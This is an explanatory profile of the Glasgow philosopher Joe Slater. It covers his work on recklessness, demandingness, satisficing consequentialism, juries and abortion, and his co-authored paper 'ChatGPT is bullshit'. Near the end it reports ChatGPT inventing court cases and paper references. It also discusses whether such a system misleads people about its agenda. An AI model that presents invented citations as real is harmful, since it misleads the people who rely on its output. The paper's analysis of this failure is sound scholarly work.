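# Joe Slater, moral and political philosopher at the University of Glasgow: career, research and writing on AI

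## Who is Joe Slater, and how did his career begin?

Joe Slater is a moral and political philosopher who works as a lecturer at the University of Glasgow. Outside his field, he is best known for "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), a paper he wrote with Michael Townsen Hicks and James Humphries. They argue that large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text without concern for whether it is true. By then Slater had spent a decade on older questions about when people deserve blame and how much morality can require of them.

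Joe Slater's research is mainly in normative and applied ethics, according to his 2024 University of Glasgow profile. Normative ethics studies which general principles make actions right or wrong. Applied ethics addresses particular moral questions, such as whether abortion is permissible or whether juries are a good way to decide guilt. Slater has published on both of these questions, on the rationality of sports fans, and on what people owe to the global poor, a question that goes back to his doctorate.

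### Education and posts

Slater wrote both of his dissertations at the University of St Andrews in Scotland. The first, *How is the culpability we assign to recklessness best accounted for in criminal law?*, is a 116-page thesis for the MPhil, a postgraduate degree below the doctorate. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, dates it to 2014. Marcia Baron and Brian McElwee were his advisers for the MPhil thesis. He completed his doctoral thesis in 2018.

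As a doctoral student, he took part in the work of the university's Centre for Ethics, Philosophy and Public Affairs (CEPPA). In May 2017, CEPPA listed his talk "Effective Altruism and its Philosophical Foundations (Or Lack Thereof)". Effective altruism is a movement that urges people to use evidence to do as much good as they can with their money and time. CEPPA also listed a lecture that month by Peter Singer, the philosopher whose argument about famine relief underlies much of Slater's thesis.

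Slater's commentary *Philanthropist Footballers* appeared on the centre's website in August 2017, according to CEPPA's archive. It was about Juan Mata, a Manchester United footballer who had pledged 1% of his income to charity, or £70,000 a year on an estimated salary of £7 million. The press had called Mata the nicest man in football. Slater asked whether giving 1% was so good, or whether most people should be doing it anyway.

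He has kept his connection with CEPPA, which lists him as a member and as a Glasgow lecturer working on demandingness, friendship and supererogation (doing more than duty requires). Some members come from other universities, according to CEPPA's *People* page. When "ChatGPT is bullshit" came out, CEPPA congratulated "CEPPA's (and Glasgow's) very own Joe Slater".

Slater was at Glasgow by 2023, when his article *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* appeared with that affiliation. No public source gives his start date or names any post he held between his doctorate and Glasgow. His title is "Lecturer in Moral or Political Philosophy" on the University of Glasgow's *Law and Philosophy* page, but the 2024 profile has "and" instead of "or". The *Law and Philosophy* page also lists recklessness in criminal law, the subject of his first dissertation, among his interests.

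### The 2014 dissertation: recklessness and blame

Criminal courts usually consider a defendant's state of mind as well as the harm done. Someone who intends a harm aims at it, while someone who is negligent takes less care than a reasonable person would. Recklessness lies somewhere between the two. Slater's dissertation starts from the widely shared view that people can be to blame for what they do recklessly, and that recklessness involves taking a risk. There is little agreement beyond that, including on whether the person must have foreseen the risk and whether it matters if they cared.

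English law has defined recklessness differently at different times. Crosby, a law lecturer at Teesside, distinguishes several tests. Under the subjective test, which lawyers associate with the 1957 case of *Cunningham*, a defendant is reckless only if he knew of the risk and went ahead. Cunningham had torn a gas meter off a wall to steal the money inside, and the escaping gas harmed a woman next door, so his guilt depended on whether he had foreseen that someone might be hurt. Under the objective test, from the *Caldwell* case, a defendant is also reckless if he gave no thought to a risk that would have been obvious to an ordinary person. Under a further test, a defendant is reckless if he was indifferent to whether there was a risk at all. The House of Lords abandoned the *Caldwell* test in 2003, in a case about two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to some newspapers behind a shop.

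Both main tests for recklessness are flawed. Crosby argues in *Recklessness: The Continuing Search for a Definition* that the subjective test is too narrow because it misses some people who are morally to blame. A man who cares so little about others that the danger never crosses his mind has a complete defence. The objective test can be unjust because it convicts people who lacked the capacity to foresee the harm, as a young child might. Crosby proposes asking why the defendant gave the risk no thought.

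Slater criticises several definitions that judges and scholars have proposed, then asks what makes anyone culpable for anything. He finds two theories plausible. According to the choice theory, people are culpable for what they choose. This fits the subjective test, because someone who never noticed a risk never chose to run it. The agency theory ties culpability more broadly to what people's conduct shows about them as agents. Slater connects it with the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who holds that failing to notice a danger can itself be a sign of culpable indifference. If a driver races past a school at home time without thinking of the children, a choice theorist has trouble identifying a fault in his state of mind, while on Duff's approach his failure to think of them is a large part of the fault.

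Slater sides with Duff because he thinks Duff's position is more useful to criminal law in general and fits much better with how people ordinarily blame and punish. The second reason is easier to resist. A choice theorist can grant that people resent thoughtlessness and still deny that the state should imprison anyone for it, because the standard for conviction should be stricter than the standard for resentment. Slater relies on everyday blame as evidence again in his doctoral thesis.

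### Singer's argument and the demandingness objection

For his doctorate, Slater moved from criminal law to a debate that took off in 1972, when Singer published "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Singer asks the reader to imagine walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. In *Psychological Difficulty and the Demands of Beneficence*, saving the child means sacrificing expensive shoes, a suit and getting to work on time. Nearly everyone agrees that the passer-by must make this sacrifice.

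Singer explains that verdict with the principle that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. He adds that it makes no moral difference how far away the victim is, or how many others could help instead. People in rich countries can prevent deaths abroad by donating to aid agencies, so the principle applies to donations as well as to the ruined suit.

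The principle is demanding because it applies again after each donation. There is always another child to save, and the next sum of money is seldom as important as a life. Read strictly, the principle requires people to keep giving until a further gift would hurt them more than it would help anyone else. They would have to give up holidays, restaurant meals and most savings long before that point.

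The demandingness objection is that a moral theory requiring this much requires too much, and that philosophers should therefore reject or modify it. Philosophers usually raise it against consequentialism, the family of theories on which the moral status of an action depends on its consequences, of which utilitarianism is the best known. Maximising consequentialism always requires the action with the best available outcome, so going to the cinema is wrong if the ticket money would have done more good elsewhere.

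Giving up consequentialism does not remove the demandingness problem, however, and Singer's pond example persuades even readers who have never heard of utilitarianism. *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (2018) points out that the problem arises both for theories that require us to promote welfare impartially and for any outlook that accepts a common-sense duty to help people greatly when the sacrifice is insignificant. The second kind of view faces the problem because so many people are in need that we constantly have opportunities to help in this way.

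The obvious response to the demandingness objection is to loosen consequentialism so that its requirements look less severe. Case (2016) describes this response in *Rethinking Demandingness* and argues that two well-known loosened versions of the theory are no less demanding than the original. Slater's thesis starts with the more basic questions of what the objection is and whether it should be taken seriously at all.

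### The doctoral thesis

The full title is "*You want me to do what?!*: a reasonable response to overly demanding moral theories". The first of its six chapters works out what the demandingness objection involves and distinguishes it from Bernard Williams's integrity objection, which philosophers often confuse with it.

Williams, a British philosopher and prominent critic of utilitarianism, told the story of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons. George is offered a job in a weapons laboratory, and if he refuses, a keener chemist will take it and push the research harder. On a utilitarian calculation, he should accept. This is not obviously a large sacrifice in the ordinary sense, since he needs the money. Williams objected that utilitarianism treats George's deepest convictions as one more item in the sum, which he must set aside whenever the total comes out against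 them. A theory could also require a rich man with no particular convictions to give up nearly everything, which would be very demanding but would not threaten his integrity. So an answer to one objection may not answer the other. For example, George's problem would remain even if there were a limit on how much money morality could require people to give.

In the second chapter, Slater turns to philosophers who think the demandingness objection has no force. One way to argue this is to distrust the intuition behind the objection, because the people who find Singer's conclusion excessive tend to be those who would have to pay, and their sense of what is too much may be self-serving. Another is to point out that a morality that lets the rich keep their money is hard on the poor, who go without. Calling only Singer's view demanding assumes that what a theory requires of people matters more than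 what it allows to happen to them.

Slater contends that the arguments he considers for a more demanding morality fail. He also rejects what he calls the "extreme" view because it would leave unexplained much of our moral phenomenology, meaning what moral life is like from the inside. People feel guilt about some failures and not others, and they admire a stranger who gives away a kidney without thinking that everyone else has done wrong. If morality always required the most good possible, much of that experience would be a mistake. This counts against the extreme view, but a philosopher who already suspects those feelings of being self-serving will be content to call them mistaken. The argument is therefore most persuasive to readers who are still undecided.

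If the objection stands, the usual explanation for it is the size of the sacrifice a theory demands. In his third chapter, Slater looks for other sources and suggests social and psychological factors as candidates. In the fourth, he tests two existing theories whose verdicts can take account of such factors.

Liam Murphy treats helping the needy as a shared project. Each person must do what would be their fair share if everyone helped, but need not make up for those who refuse. If ten people could end a famine by giving £100 each and nine refuse, Murphy's theory requires £100 from the tenth, while Singer's principle might require £1,000. Critics reply that this looks wrong in the pond case, because if two children are drowning and the only other bystander walks off, few people think that saving one child is enough. Richard Miller's proposal concerns character more than single acts. He argues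 that people should care about the needy so much that caring any more would put their own lives at significant risk of going worse, but they need not care more than that. Slater later wrote a separate article against Miller's principle.

The fifth chapter returns to blame and discusses a proposal by Brian McElwee, one of the advisers on the first dissertation, that some actions are too demanding because they are difficult. The idea has some appeal, because an action's difficulty doesn't always match the sacrifice it involves. Giving away a large sum may take a few seconds at a computer, while apologising to an enemy can be very hard even though it involves little sacrifice.

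Slater agrees that difficulty affects how much people blame one another, but he thinks it does so by providing an excuse. As in criminal law, to excuse someone is to accept that the act was wrong but blame them less for it, or not at all. If difficulty is an excuse in this sense, the fact that an act is hard doesn't show that it was never a duty.

Slater's next argument may be the most important in the thesis. A person who breaks a duty normally needs an excuse to escape blame, but people do less than the best all the time and nobody expects an excuse. Someone who spends a free afternoon reading a novel instead of raising money for a hospital does not have to plead exhaustion. This suggests that they broke no duty, and therefore that there is no default obligation to do the best. On this view, maximising consequentialism is wrong to start with a duty to produce the best outcome, which leaves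 its defenders to look for exemptions.

McElwee takes a partly similar view in *Demandingness objections in ethics*, arguing that these objections apply more to a theory's account of what morality requires than to its ranking of actions from better to worse. A philosopher can therefore agree with consequentialists that the hospital appeal would be the better use of an afternoon and still deny that anyone has to do it.

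The strength of Slater's argument depends on how closely blame corresponds to wrongness. Consequentialists usually separate the two by arguing that blaming is itself an action with consequences, and that blaming everyone for every lost opportunity would do more harm than good. So the absence of blame for the novel reader may show only that blame would be pointless. To reply, Slater has to claim that ordinary blame is some evidence of duty, which is close to the assumption he made about recklessness in 2014.

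Slater's final chapter proposes that duties depend on what is reasonable, rather than on a standing duty to do the best. He treats reasonableness as relative, with no single standard that holds everywhere. He suggests that such a theory can avoid demandingness objections, since an unreasonable demand would never become an obligation.

The proposal answers the objection, though perhaps a little too easily. "Too demanding" and "unreasonable to demand" are close in meaning, so the theory needs an independent account of reasonableness to explain why the line between duty and generosity falls where it does. The relativism is also a problem, because if the standard depended on what people in a society expect of each other, a society that expected almost nothing for the distant poor would owe them almost nothing. Singer wrote his essay to change that kind of expectation.

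## What does he argue in moral and political philosophy?

Most of Slater's articles in moral philosophy address how much morality can require of people, which was the question of his doctoral thesis. He has also written about when courts should do without juries and about two well-known arguments against abortion. He published his articles on satisficing consequentialism and his main paper on juries before "ChatGPT is bullshit" appeared in June 2024. Since then he has published on Kant, abortion, moral concepts and what consequentialists can know.

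### Satisficing consequentialism

In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote proposed satisficing consequentialism, a less demanding alternative to maximising consequentialism. It permits any action whose outcome is good enough, even if a better one was available. But it is hard to decide what counts as good enough. A standard close to the best possible outcome makes the theory nearly as demanding as the maximising version, while a much lower one permits actions that almost everyone would call monstrous.

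Tim Mulgan made this point with a story that Slater retells in his 2023 article. A trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. A passer-by could save everyone by pushing a heavy sandbag into its path. She could also shoot a bystander called Bob, whose body would fall on the track and stop the trolley. Shooting Bob leaves ten of the eleven people alive, which is about 91% of the good available if every life counts equally. A theory that requires only 90% therefore permits the murder, even though she could have used the sandbag instead.

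In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulated several versions of the theory and argued that all of them allow people to prevent good outcomes gratuitously. Slater thinks this objection is more serious than the familiar one that consequentialism would let a surgeon kill one person to provide organs for five. A maximiser can at least reply that the killing had the best consequences, whereas a satisficer has to defend a killing even when another option would have had better ones.

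In *Willpower Satisficing* (2019), Richard Yetter Chappell tried to rescue the theory by limiting the effort it requires. He argued that morality can require only a certain amount of willpower from a person in a given situation. Within that limit, she must do as much good as she can. She may choose to use more willpower, but then she must do the most good possible for the effort she makes.

The ceiling depends on blame. It is the effort a person must be willing to make to count as caring adequately about others, so it is higher for a selfish person, who has more to overcome. Chappell measures willpower rather than financial cost because the same sacrifice can be easier or harder to make. Someone who sets up a large charity payment while sleepwalking, and only has to leave it in place, loses as much money as someone who must decide to donate, but may find the sacrifice much easier.

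Chappell's rule gives the right answer in a case from Joe Horton. Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building, and a bystander can save one or both, but saving either number means the building will crush her arms. She is permitted to do nothing, since the sacrifice is so great. If she does step in, it seems wrong to save only one child when she could save both with no further sacrifice. An ordinary satisficer has trouble explaining why, but Chappell can explain it by saying that saving one child wastes effort that could have saved two.

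In his thesis, Slater treated difficulty as an excuse for wrongdoing. In his later articles on Chappell, he argues that Chappell's theory fails, without contesting the idea that effort can affect what is permissible.

His first objection, published in *Utilitas* in 2020, was that the theory is too harsh on generous people. It requires anyone who goes beyond duty to do so efficiently, so someone who treats his mother to a meal at his favourite restaurant does wrong if her favourite would have produced slightly more happiness. A donor who gives a large part of her income to the second-best charity also does wrong. Most people would think it absurd to condemn either of them, so Slater concludes that the theory doesn't match ordinary moral judgement.

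Chappell had anticipated a related worry, that his theory would never let people spend willpower on hobbies such as running marathons, and called it the most serious objection to his view. He tentatively answered that a lifelong policy of giving up such projects would take a great deal of willpower, even if each choice looked easy. Slater later admitted that a committed satisficer could also accept the restaurant verdict and call the wrong minor.

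Slater's 2023 objection is that the theory still permits murder. He changes Horton's case so that saving both children is very slightly harder than saving one, because the second child has a cold that the rescuer will catch. The bystander now has these options:

- She can do nothing, which is permissible because nobody would blame her for keeping her arms.
- She can lose her arms and save one child.
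- She can lose her arms, catch a cold and save both children.

Saving one child now takes less effort than saving two, so it does the most good possible for that level of effort, and Chappell's rule permits it. Slater thinks it is obviously wrong for someone who has given up both arms to let a child die to avoid a cold. The rule would also permit a killing, as long as the killing is slightly easier than the harmless alternative and both are hard enough to be optional.

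This objection is strong because Chappell shares the intuition behind it. He writes that it is never permissible to do a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. He could raise the ceiling in Mulgan's original story, since people would blame a passer-by who wouldn't push a sandbag. But in the revised Horton case, raising the ceiling would require someone to lose both arms.

Slater then considers some repairs to satisficing, such as requiring people to do the most good they can at roughly the same effort. Suppose each £50 saves a child, and a donor finds any gift from £50 to £99 about equally easy but £100 noticeably harder. Under the revised rule, giving £50 is wrong because £99 would also buy the child some toys, yet giving £99 is permissible even though one more pound would save a second child. If the donor had to reapply the rule after each increase, she would keep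 finding that she could give a little more, until the demands on her were as extreme as those the theory was meant to avoid.

A more promising repair divides the extra good an action would do by the extra effort it would take. If the result is high enough, the harder action is compulsory. This deals with the child and the cold, but Slater objects that it goes wrong for people with unusual motives. He imagines a woman who can reach the sandbag or the gun only by losing her legs, so she is allowed to stay where she is. She hates Bob so much that she would find it much harder to walk to the sandbag than to the gun, and this extra effort is so large that under the rule she may shoot him.

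Chappell partly answers this case by arguing that malice is incompatible with adequate concern for others, so a malicious person's ceiling rises until she has to overcome it. This works when she would do more good by leaving people alone. But shooting Bob saves ten people, which is better than doing nothing. To forbid the shooting, Chappell would have to raise her ceiling until she had to walk to the sandbag. She would then have a duty to lose her legs that someone without her hatred would not have.

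Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, accepts both of Slater's objections and blames them on the idea of a fixed ceiling. Weber points out that morality sometimes requires an enormous sacrifice. A man fixed to a railway track may not blow up a full passenger train to save his own life, however hard it is for him to refrain. Weber's alternative compares two actions, *a* and *b*, where *a* has the better outcome and is more burdensome:

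(goodness of *a* − goodness of *b*) ÷ (burden of *a* − burden of *b*)

If this ratio passes a threshold, *b* is impermissible. In one of Slater's examples, an easier action produces 10 units of happiness and a slightly harder one produces 10,000. If the difference in effort is one unit, the ratio is 9,990, so the easier action is very likely to be wrong. Weber notes that Slater had considered a similar formula but had kept the ceiling. Removing the ceiling does not obviously solve the problem of the woman who hates Bob, though. If effort measures burden, her hatred still increases the denominator and lowers the ratio.

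### Miller, Kant and cluelessness

Slater has also criticised non-consequentialist attempts to limit the demands of morality. In 2021 he published an article on Richard Miller's principle about how much people should care about the needy, which he had already tested in his thesis. He grants that Miller's principle has advantages over Singer's, particularly because it concerns people's dispositions, but concludes that it is inadequate.

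He wrote his two papers on Kant with Joe Saunders and Martin Sticker. Kantians distinguish perfect duties, such as the duty not to make a lying promise, from imperfect duties, such as the duty to help others, which leave people some choice about how and when to act. In *Kant and overdemandingness I* (2024), Saunders, Slater and Sticker examine two reasons for thinking that imperfect duties cannot be too demanding: they allow latitude, and a person's various duties might limit one another. They conclude that it is unclear whether either defence works.

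Neither defence helps with perfect duties, the subject of *Kant and overdemandingness II* (2025). The three philosophers discuss cases that critics have raised against Kant and agree that some are real problems. But they think the complaint that Kant demands too much can hide what has gone wrong. They suggest that Kantian ethics may need a theory of goods, an account of what is worth having or promoting, although this could create further difficulties.

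In *A Bit Less Clueless* (2026), Slater discusses a problem for consequentialists, however demanding their theory. If the moral status of an action depends on its consequences, people need some idea of those consequences to know whether they acted rightly. But even a trivial act can change who is born. A driver who stops to let someone cross may delay a couple's journey home, so that they conceive a different child, whose descendants will affect the world for centuries. Nobody can estimate the value of all these effects, so it seems nobody can know whether stopping was right.

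One reply Slater discusses is to accept that people are ignorant about the moral status of most of what they do. Accepting this is less damaging to a theory that only has to explain what makes actions right than to one that is also supposed to help people decide what to do.

### Juries

Slater (2023), in *Just Judge*, defends juries in general but argues that judges should try rape cases alone. One traditional argument for juries is that twelve people are more likely than one to reach the truth. This follows mathematically if each juror is better than chance and they judge independently. Slater doubts that jurors always meet the first condition, and they cannot meet the second if they discuss the case.

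Juries have other benefits that he takes more seriously. They involve the public in criminal justice, which makes verdicts more legitimate. They also protect people from corrupt prosecutors and unjust laws. In 2021 a jury acquitted climate activists who had damaged Shell's headquarters, although the judge had told jurors that the defendants had no legal defence. A judge sitting alone could not simply set the law aside like this.

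Because these benefits matter, Slater sets out four conditions for giving them up in a particular type of case:

1. Juries regularly return verdicts that the evidence doesn't support.
2. Their failure has serious social costs.
3. No easier reform would solve the problem.
4. Judges would do better.

He argues that judge-only trials are the better option if all four of these conditions hold. He doesn't claim that the conditions are necessary, so there could be other good reasons to dispense with a jury, such as national security.

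For the first condition, Slater notes that the conviction rate for rape and attempted rape in Scotland was 47%, compared with 87% for all crimes. He accepts that this shows little, since rape is often hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt. He relies more on Fiona Leverick's review of 28 studies using mock jurors. In all but three, jurors' verdicts were related to how far they accepted "rape myths", such as false beliefs about how a real victim would behave.

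Cheryl Thomas surveyed people who had served on juries and found little belief in these myths. She suggested that mock jurors might be unrepresentative because they volunteer. Slater replies that she hasn't explained why volunteers would be more prejudiced, and that her survey offered only "agree", "disagree" and "not sure" as answers. His best reply is that people can reject a myth in a questionnaire and still rely on it when they discuss a case, as researchers have observed in mock juries.

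More recent figures make the first two conditions harder to establish in England and Wales. Juries there now convict on 73% of rape charges, according to Counsel's *How the jury system really works*. By Slater's own reasoning, a conviction rate alone cannot prove whether juries are following the evidence. But a high rate weakens the claim that juries are reluctant to convict, and some of the social harms he describes depend on that claim. He cites evidence that victims are less likely to report a rape, and prosecutors less likely to bring charges, when they expect an acquittal.

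Slater thinks the third condition is perhaps the hardest to establish. Judges could warn jurors about rape myths at the start of a trial, but he sees no evidence yet that this would change how juries deliberate. Calling an expert witness in every case would be slow and expensive. Brian Hedden has proposed that jurors vote without discussing the case, which would stop prejudiced jurors from persuading the others but would also stop the others from correcting them.

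The evidence for the fourth condition is thin. Slater cites an American study in which judges were seven times more likely than juries to convict in rape cases where the parties knew each other and there were no aggravating factors. The data came from the 1950s, and the extra convictions would be an improvement only if they were correct. He also cites a study in which students blamed victims less after a course on victimology, and suggests that judges could have similar training. He admits that the effect might not last or carry over to real trials.

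He returned to the subject in 2026 with "Should England and Wales Reduce Jury Use?", a post on the Public Ethics Blog, after the government had proposed a much broader change. In December 2025 the justice secretary, David Lammy, announced that new "Swift Courts", with a judge sitting alone, would hear cases with a likely sentence of three years or less, according to the University of London's *Jury trials on the brink* (2026). The Institute for Government, a think tank, reports that an earlier review by Brian Leveson had recommended a judge and two magistrates for such cases. Slater notes that some welcomed Lammy's plan while others called it a "democratic outrage".

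Slater's 2023 argument offers little direct support for the plan. It applies to types of case in which juries go wrong, and a short expected sentence isn't evidence that they do. But failing to meet his four conditions wouldn't show that the plan was mistaken, because he never claimed they were necessary.

He also suggested in 2023 that judge-only trials might suit cases in which jurors are likely to be prejudiced against an ethnic minority. Some defendants from these minorities may still prefer a jury. *Public Opinion on the Jury Trial*, a paper on the bill that would restrict jury trials, reports that people from Black ethnic groups were more likely to prefer a jury if charged with a crime.

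### Abortion

Both of Slater's papers on abortion criticise arguments against it. The first concerns the impairment argument, which Perry Hendricks proposed in 2018. Hendricks starts from the claim that it is wrong to give a fetus fetal alcohol syndrome by drinking during pregnancy. He adds that if it is wrong to impair something to some degree, it is also wrong, other things being equal, to impair it more severely. He holds that abortion impairs a fetus more severely than alcohol does, and concludes that abortion is usually wrong. The argument's appeal is that it is supposed to work even if a fetus is not a person.

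Critics can reply that other things are not equal, for example because an abortion may spare a woman from an unwanted pregnancy. Hendricks and Bruce Blackshaw therefore strengthened the argument by requiring that the reason the lesser impairment is wrong also apply to the greater one. They took this reason from Don Marquis, who argued that killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, a "future like ours". Blackshaw described on a BMJ blog how he realised that this idea could improve the impairment argument.

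In *The SIA Can't Just Go with the FLO* (2024), Slater objects that the strengthened impairment argument now depends on Marquis's account. To stand on its own, it would need another plausible reason why impairing a fetus is wrong, and that reason would also have to apply to abortion. Gillham had made a similar objection in *Strengthened impairment argument*. Blackshaw and Hendricks maintain that their argument differs importantly from Marquis's. If Slater is right, anyone who rejects Marquis's account has no separate reason to accept their argument.

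In 2025 he addressed Marquis's "future like ours" argument directly. He considers it one of the most persuasive arguments against abortion but thinks it proves too much. If it is wrong to prevent a valuable future, contraception might seem wrong too. Marquis tried to avoid such results by requiring that an identifiable individual lose the future, but Slater argues that this restriction doesn't save the argument. Even if both of Slater's papers succeed, they don't show that abortion is permissible, because there are other arguments against it.

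### Other writing

In *Open-textured moral concepts* (2025), Slater argues that some moral concepts have open texture, an idea he takes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. A concept has open texture if its meaning doesn't settle in advance how it applies to every new case. Slater also wrote the *History of Utilitarianism* entry for the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2023).

His book reviews include one in 2019 of Jamie Carlin Watson's *Winning Votes by Abusing Reason*, which asks whether people can learn anything from what politicians tell them. In 2024 he contributed to a journal symposium on Alfred Archer and Jake Wojtowicz's *Why It's OK to Be a Sports Fan*. According to PhilPeople, its topics include the kind of love fans have for their teams and whether being a fan distorts their beliefs.

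## How did he come to write about ChatGPT, and what did the paper argue?

Slater first published on artificial minds while he was a doctoral student. In *Androids* (2017), an eight-page chapter in the book *Alien and Philosophy*, he considers whether an android like Ash could have rights. Ash is the science officer in the film *Alien*, and his crewmates learn only late in the story that he is a machine.

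The simplest answer is that only human beings have moral status, meaning that only they matter morally for their own sake. Singer calls this speciesism and thinks it is abhorrent, like racism and sexism. But if being human isn't what matters, something else must be, and an android might have it. One candidate Slater discusses is autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own life. Some philosophers favour it because it helps to explain other moral ideas. Babies are a difficulty for this proposal, since they matter but can't yet govern their own lives.

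No source says that this chapter led to Slater's work on ChatGPT, and the subjects are quite different. "ChatGPT is bullshit" explicitly sets aside whether the program is conscious, autonomous or morally responsible.

### The co-authors and the origin of the paper

Michael Townsen Hicks is a lecturer in philosophy of science and technology at Glasgow. He works on how people use scientific theories, especially in physics, to understand what is possible. According to his 2024 university profile, he also studies how people communicate about science and new technologies, which is close to the paper's subject. James Humphries is a lecturer in political theory who specialises in autonomy, political obligation, justice, and anarchist and Marxist thought. According to his September 2024 university profile, he had also been working on AI recently.

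The three have written little about the paper's origins. In their acknowledgements, they thank the university's Large Language Model reading group and three other philosophers, including Fenner Tanswell, whose account of open texture Slater later used in his article on moral concepts. Discussions among colleagues therefore probably contributed to the paper, but no written source gives Slater's own reasons for taking up the subject.

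All three authors talked about the paper with Ed Zitron on his podcast *Better Offline* later in 2024. Cool Zone Media describes the episode, *The Academics That Think ChatGPT Is BS*, as a "free-wheeling conversation" about ChatGPT's mediocrity and how it is not built to represent the world.

### Predicting the next word

The paper's argument depends on how language models produce text. Developers give a model a huge amount of writing, mostly from the internet, make it repeatedly guess the next word, and use feedback on each guess to adjust it. The model gradually becomes a statistical record of which words tend to follow which. It assigns each word a position in an abstract space with many dimensions, close to other words that occur in similar contexts. Slater and his co-authors say that nobody knows how similar these dimensions are to what people think of as meaning, because the model arrives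 at them through training.

When someone types a question, the model represents the text so far in a similar way and calculates how likely each possible next word is. It picks one of the more likely words, adds it to the text and starts again. After "The capital of Scotland is", for example, it will probably pick "Edinburgh", because most such sentences continue that way. A setting called the temperature controls how often the model picks a word other than the most likely one. A higher temperature makes the writing seem more creative but also makes falsehoods more likely.

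Nothing in this process checks whether a sentence is true. A likely continuation is often true because people often write true things, but the model can also produce a plausible answer without any facts to support it.

In 2023 a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a court brief, and most of the cases he cited did not exist. The judge complained of "bogus judicial decisions, with bogus quotes and bogus internal citations". Legal citations have a standard form, usually with two parties, a court and a year, so a program that imitates legal writing well can produce a citation for a case that does not exist. When researchers tested ChatGPT on biological subjects, it gave them five references to nonexistent papers, with database numbers that belonged to unrelated ones.

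The authors doubted that an obvious remedy, connecting the model to a search engine, a database or a mathematical program, would work well. The model writes its queries as it writes everything else, by estimating what would look right, so they thought it could send the wrong query or misinterpret the result. They cited tests from 2023 in which access to the program Wolfram Alpha only moderately improved ChatGPT's performance at simple mathematics.

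This part of the paper has dated badly. Language models are now far better at mathematics and at using other programs, partly because developers have trained them to reason step by step. The authors knew that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, planned to do this, but they doubted that it would completely solve the problem and thought the result might be a broader form of AI than a large language model.

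### Neither lies nor hallucinations

On the traditional definition, which Slater and his co-authors adopt, a person lies by saying something they believe to be false and intending others to believe it. To lie about the court cases, ChatGPT would have had to believe it had made them up and want the lawyer to think they were real. Slater and his co-authors see strong reasons to doubt that ChatGPT has beliefs it intends to share. They also argue that it is not designed to convey the truth or to hide it.

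Most people call these errors "hallucinations". The word suggests that the model perceives the world and has misperceived it, though not that it is dishonest. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, published in *Scientific American* on 17 July 2024, compares ChatGPT with Macbeth, who sees a dagger that isn't there. Macbeth's eyesight normally works and has failed this time, but ChatGPT doesn't perceive anything, so its errors can't be failures of perception. It also produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, whereas on some theories of perception a hallucination departs from the normal process.

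The journalist Benj Edwards had suggested replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation", a psychological term for filling a gap in memory with an invention, without meaning to deceive. Slater and his co-authors think this still makes falsehoods sound exceptional. A model predicts the next word even when its answer is right, so it doesn't fill gaps only when it is wrong.

They also complain that both terms encourage people to think of the program as human. "Bullshit" has the same drawback, since it also describes something people do.

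### Frankfurt's account of bullshit

The paper's idea of bullshit comes from the Princeton philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who first published his essay on it in 1986 and turned it into a short book in 2005. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. A student who talks confidently about a book he hasn't read may say several true things, but he would just as happily have said something else.

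Frankfurt's account has a negative condition, that the speaker does not care whether what he says is true, and a positive condition, that he tries to deceive people about what he is up to. The student wants the class to think he is telling them about the book, when he is trying to look prepared.

Frankfurt presents this deception as essential to bullshit, but Slater and his co-authors point out that some of his own examples seem to lack it. When Fania Pascal was ill, she told her friend, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that she felt like a dog that had been run over. It is hard to believe that she was trying to deceive him about how much she knew about such dogs. Frankfurt also counts advertising as a classic case of bullshit, including Marlboro's advertisements linking smokers with brave cowboys. Slater and his co-authors doubt that the advertisers were even pretending to believe in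 this link, since everyone expects advertisers to say misleading things.

They conclude that Frankfurt was describing more than one thing, and offer three definitions:

- Bullshit in general is anything said or written by someone who is indifferent to whether it is true.
- Hard bullshit is bullshit that comes with an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda.
- Soft bullshit is bullshit without that intention.

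The student produces hard bullshit, while Pascal's remark is soft bullshit. The general term is useful when a speaker clearly doesn't care about the truth but it is unclear whether he is hiding this. The paper counts soft bullshit as bullshit because Frankfurt feared that indifference to truth would damage institutions that depend on people telling true from false, and this can happen whether or not anyone means to deceive.

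### Why ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to say true things. If it does have intentions, they must fit what its designers built it to do, which is to produce text that people cannot tell from human writing, so it would aim to be convincing rather than accurate. It may still be right more often than chance, but so may a human bullshitter, because some truth makes bullshit more believable.

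Indifference to the truth doesn't seem to be enough to make ChatGPT a bullshitter, since rocks are indifferent to it too and aren't bullshitters. The authors raise this problem and reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and appears to make statements independently of its users and designers. A book may contain bullshit, but it doesn't produce any. Their case therefore also depends on ChatGPT's sentences looking like sincere claims.

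The second half depends on how developers train the model. The *Scientific American* article mentions that human trainers refine a chatbot's predictions by judging whether its replies are sensible. Trainers can also prefer accurate replies, and developers now reward models for correct answers to problems that a computer can check. If training determines a system's aims, as the authors suppose here, training for accuracy seems to give it some aim of being right. The authors could still rely on the first half, since a program with no intentions doesn't intend to be right, however it was trained.

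The paper's claim that ChatGPT produces bullshit does not show how often it is wrong. Slater and his co-authors accept that it is bullshitting even when it is right, so by their definition a chatbot that never made a mistake could still produce soft bullshit. They also conclude that people should be wary of relying on its output. That advice needs separate evidence about errors, such as the invented court cases, and becomes weaker as models improve.

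### What the hard version must assume

To show that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, Slater and his co-authors need to find an intention to mislead people about its agenda. They first consider the intentions of the people who use it. A student who hands in a ChatGPT essay doesn't care whether it is accurate but wants the marker to think that an attentive person wrote it. In that case, the student is the bullshitter and uses ChatGPT as a "bullshit machine".

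Slater and his co-authors are not quite satisfied with this, because a student can also bullshit with a pen or a thesaurus, and nobody calls those bullshit machines. ChatGPT contributes more than a pen because it writes the essay, but less than a human bullshitter, who can bullshit on his own initiative.

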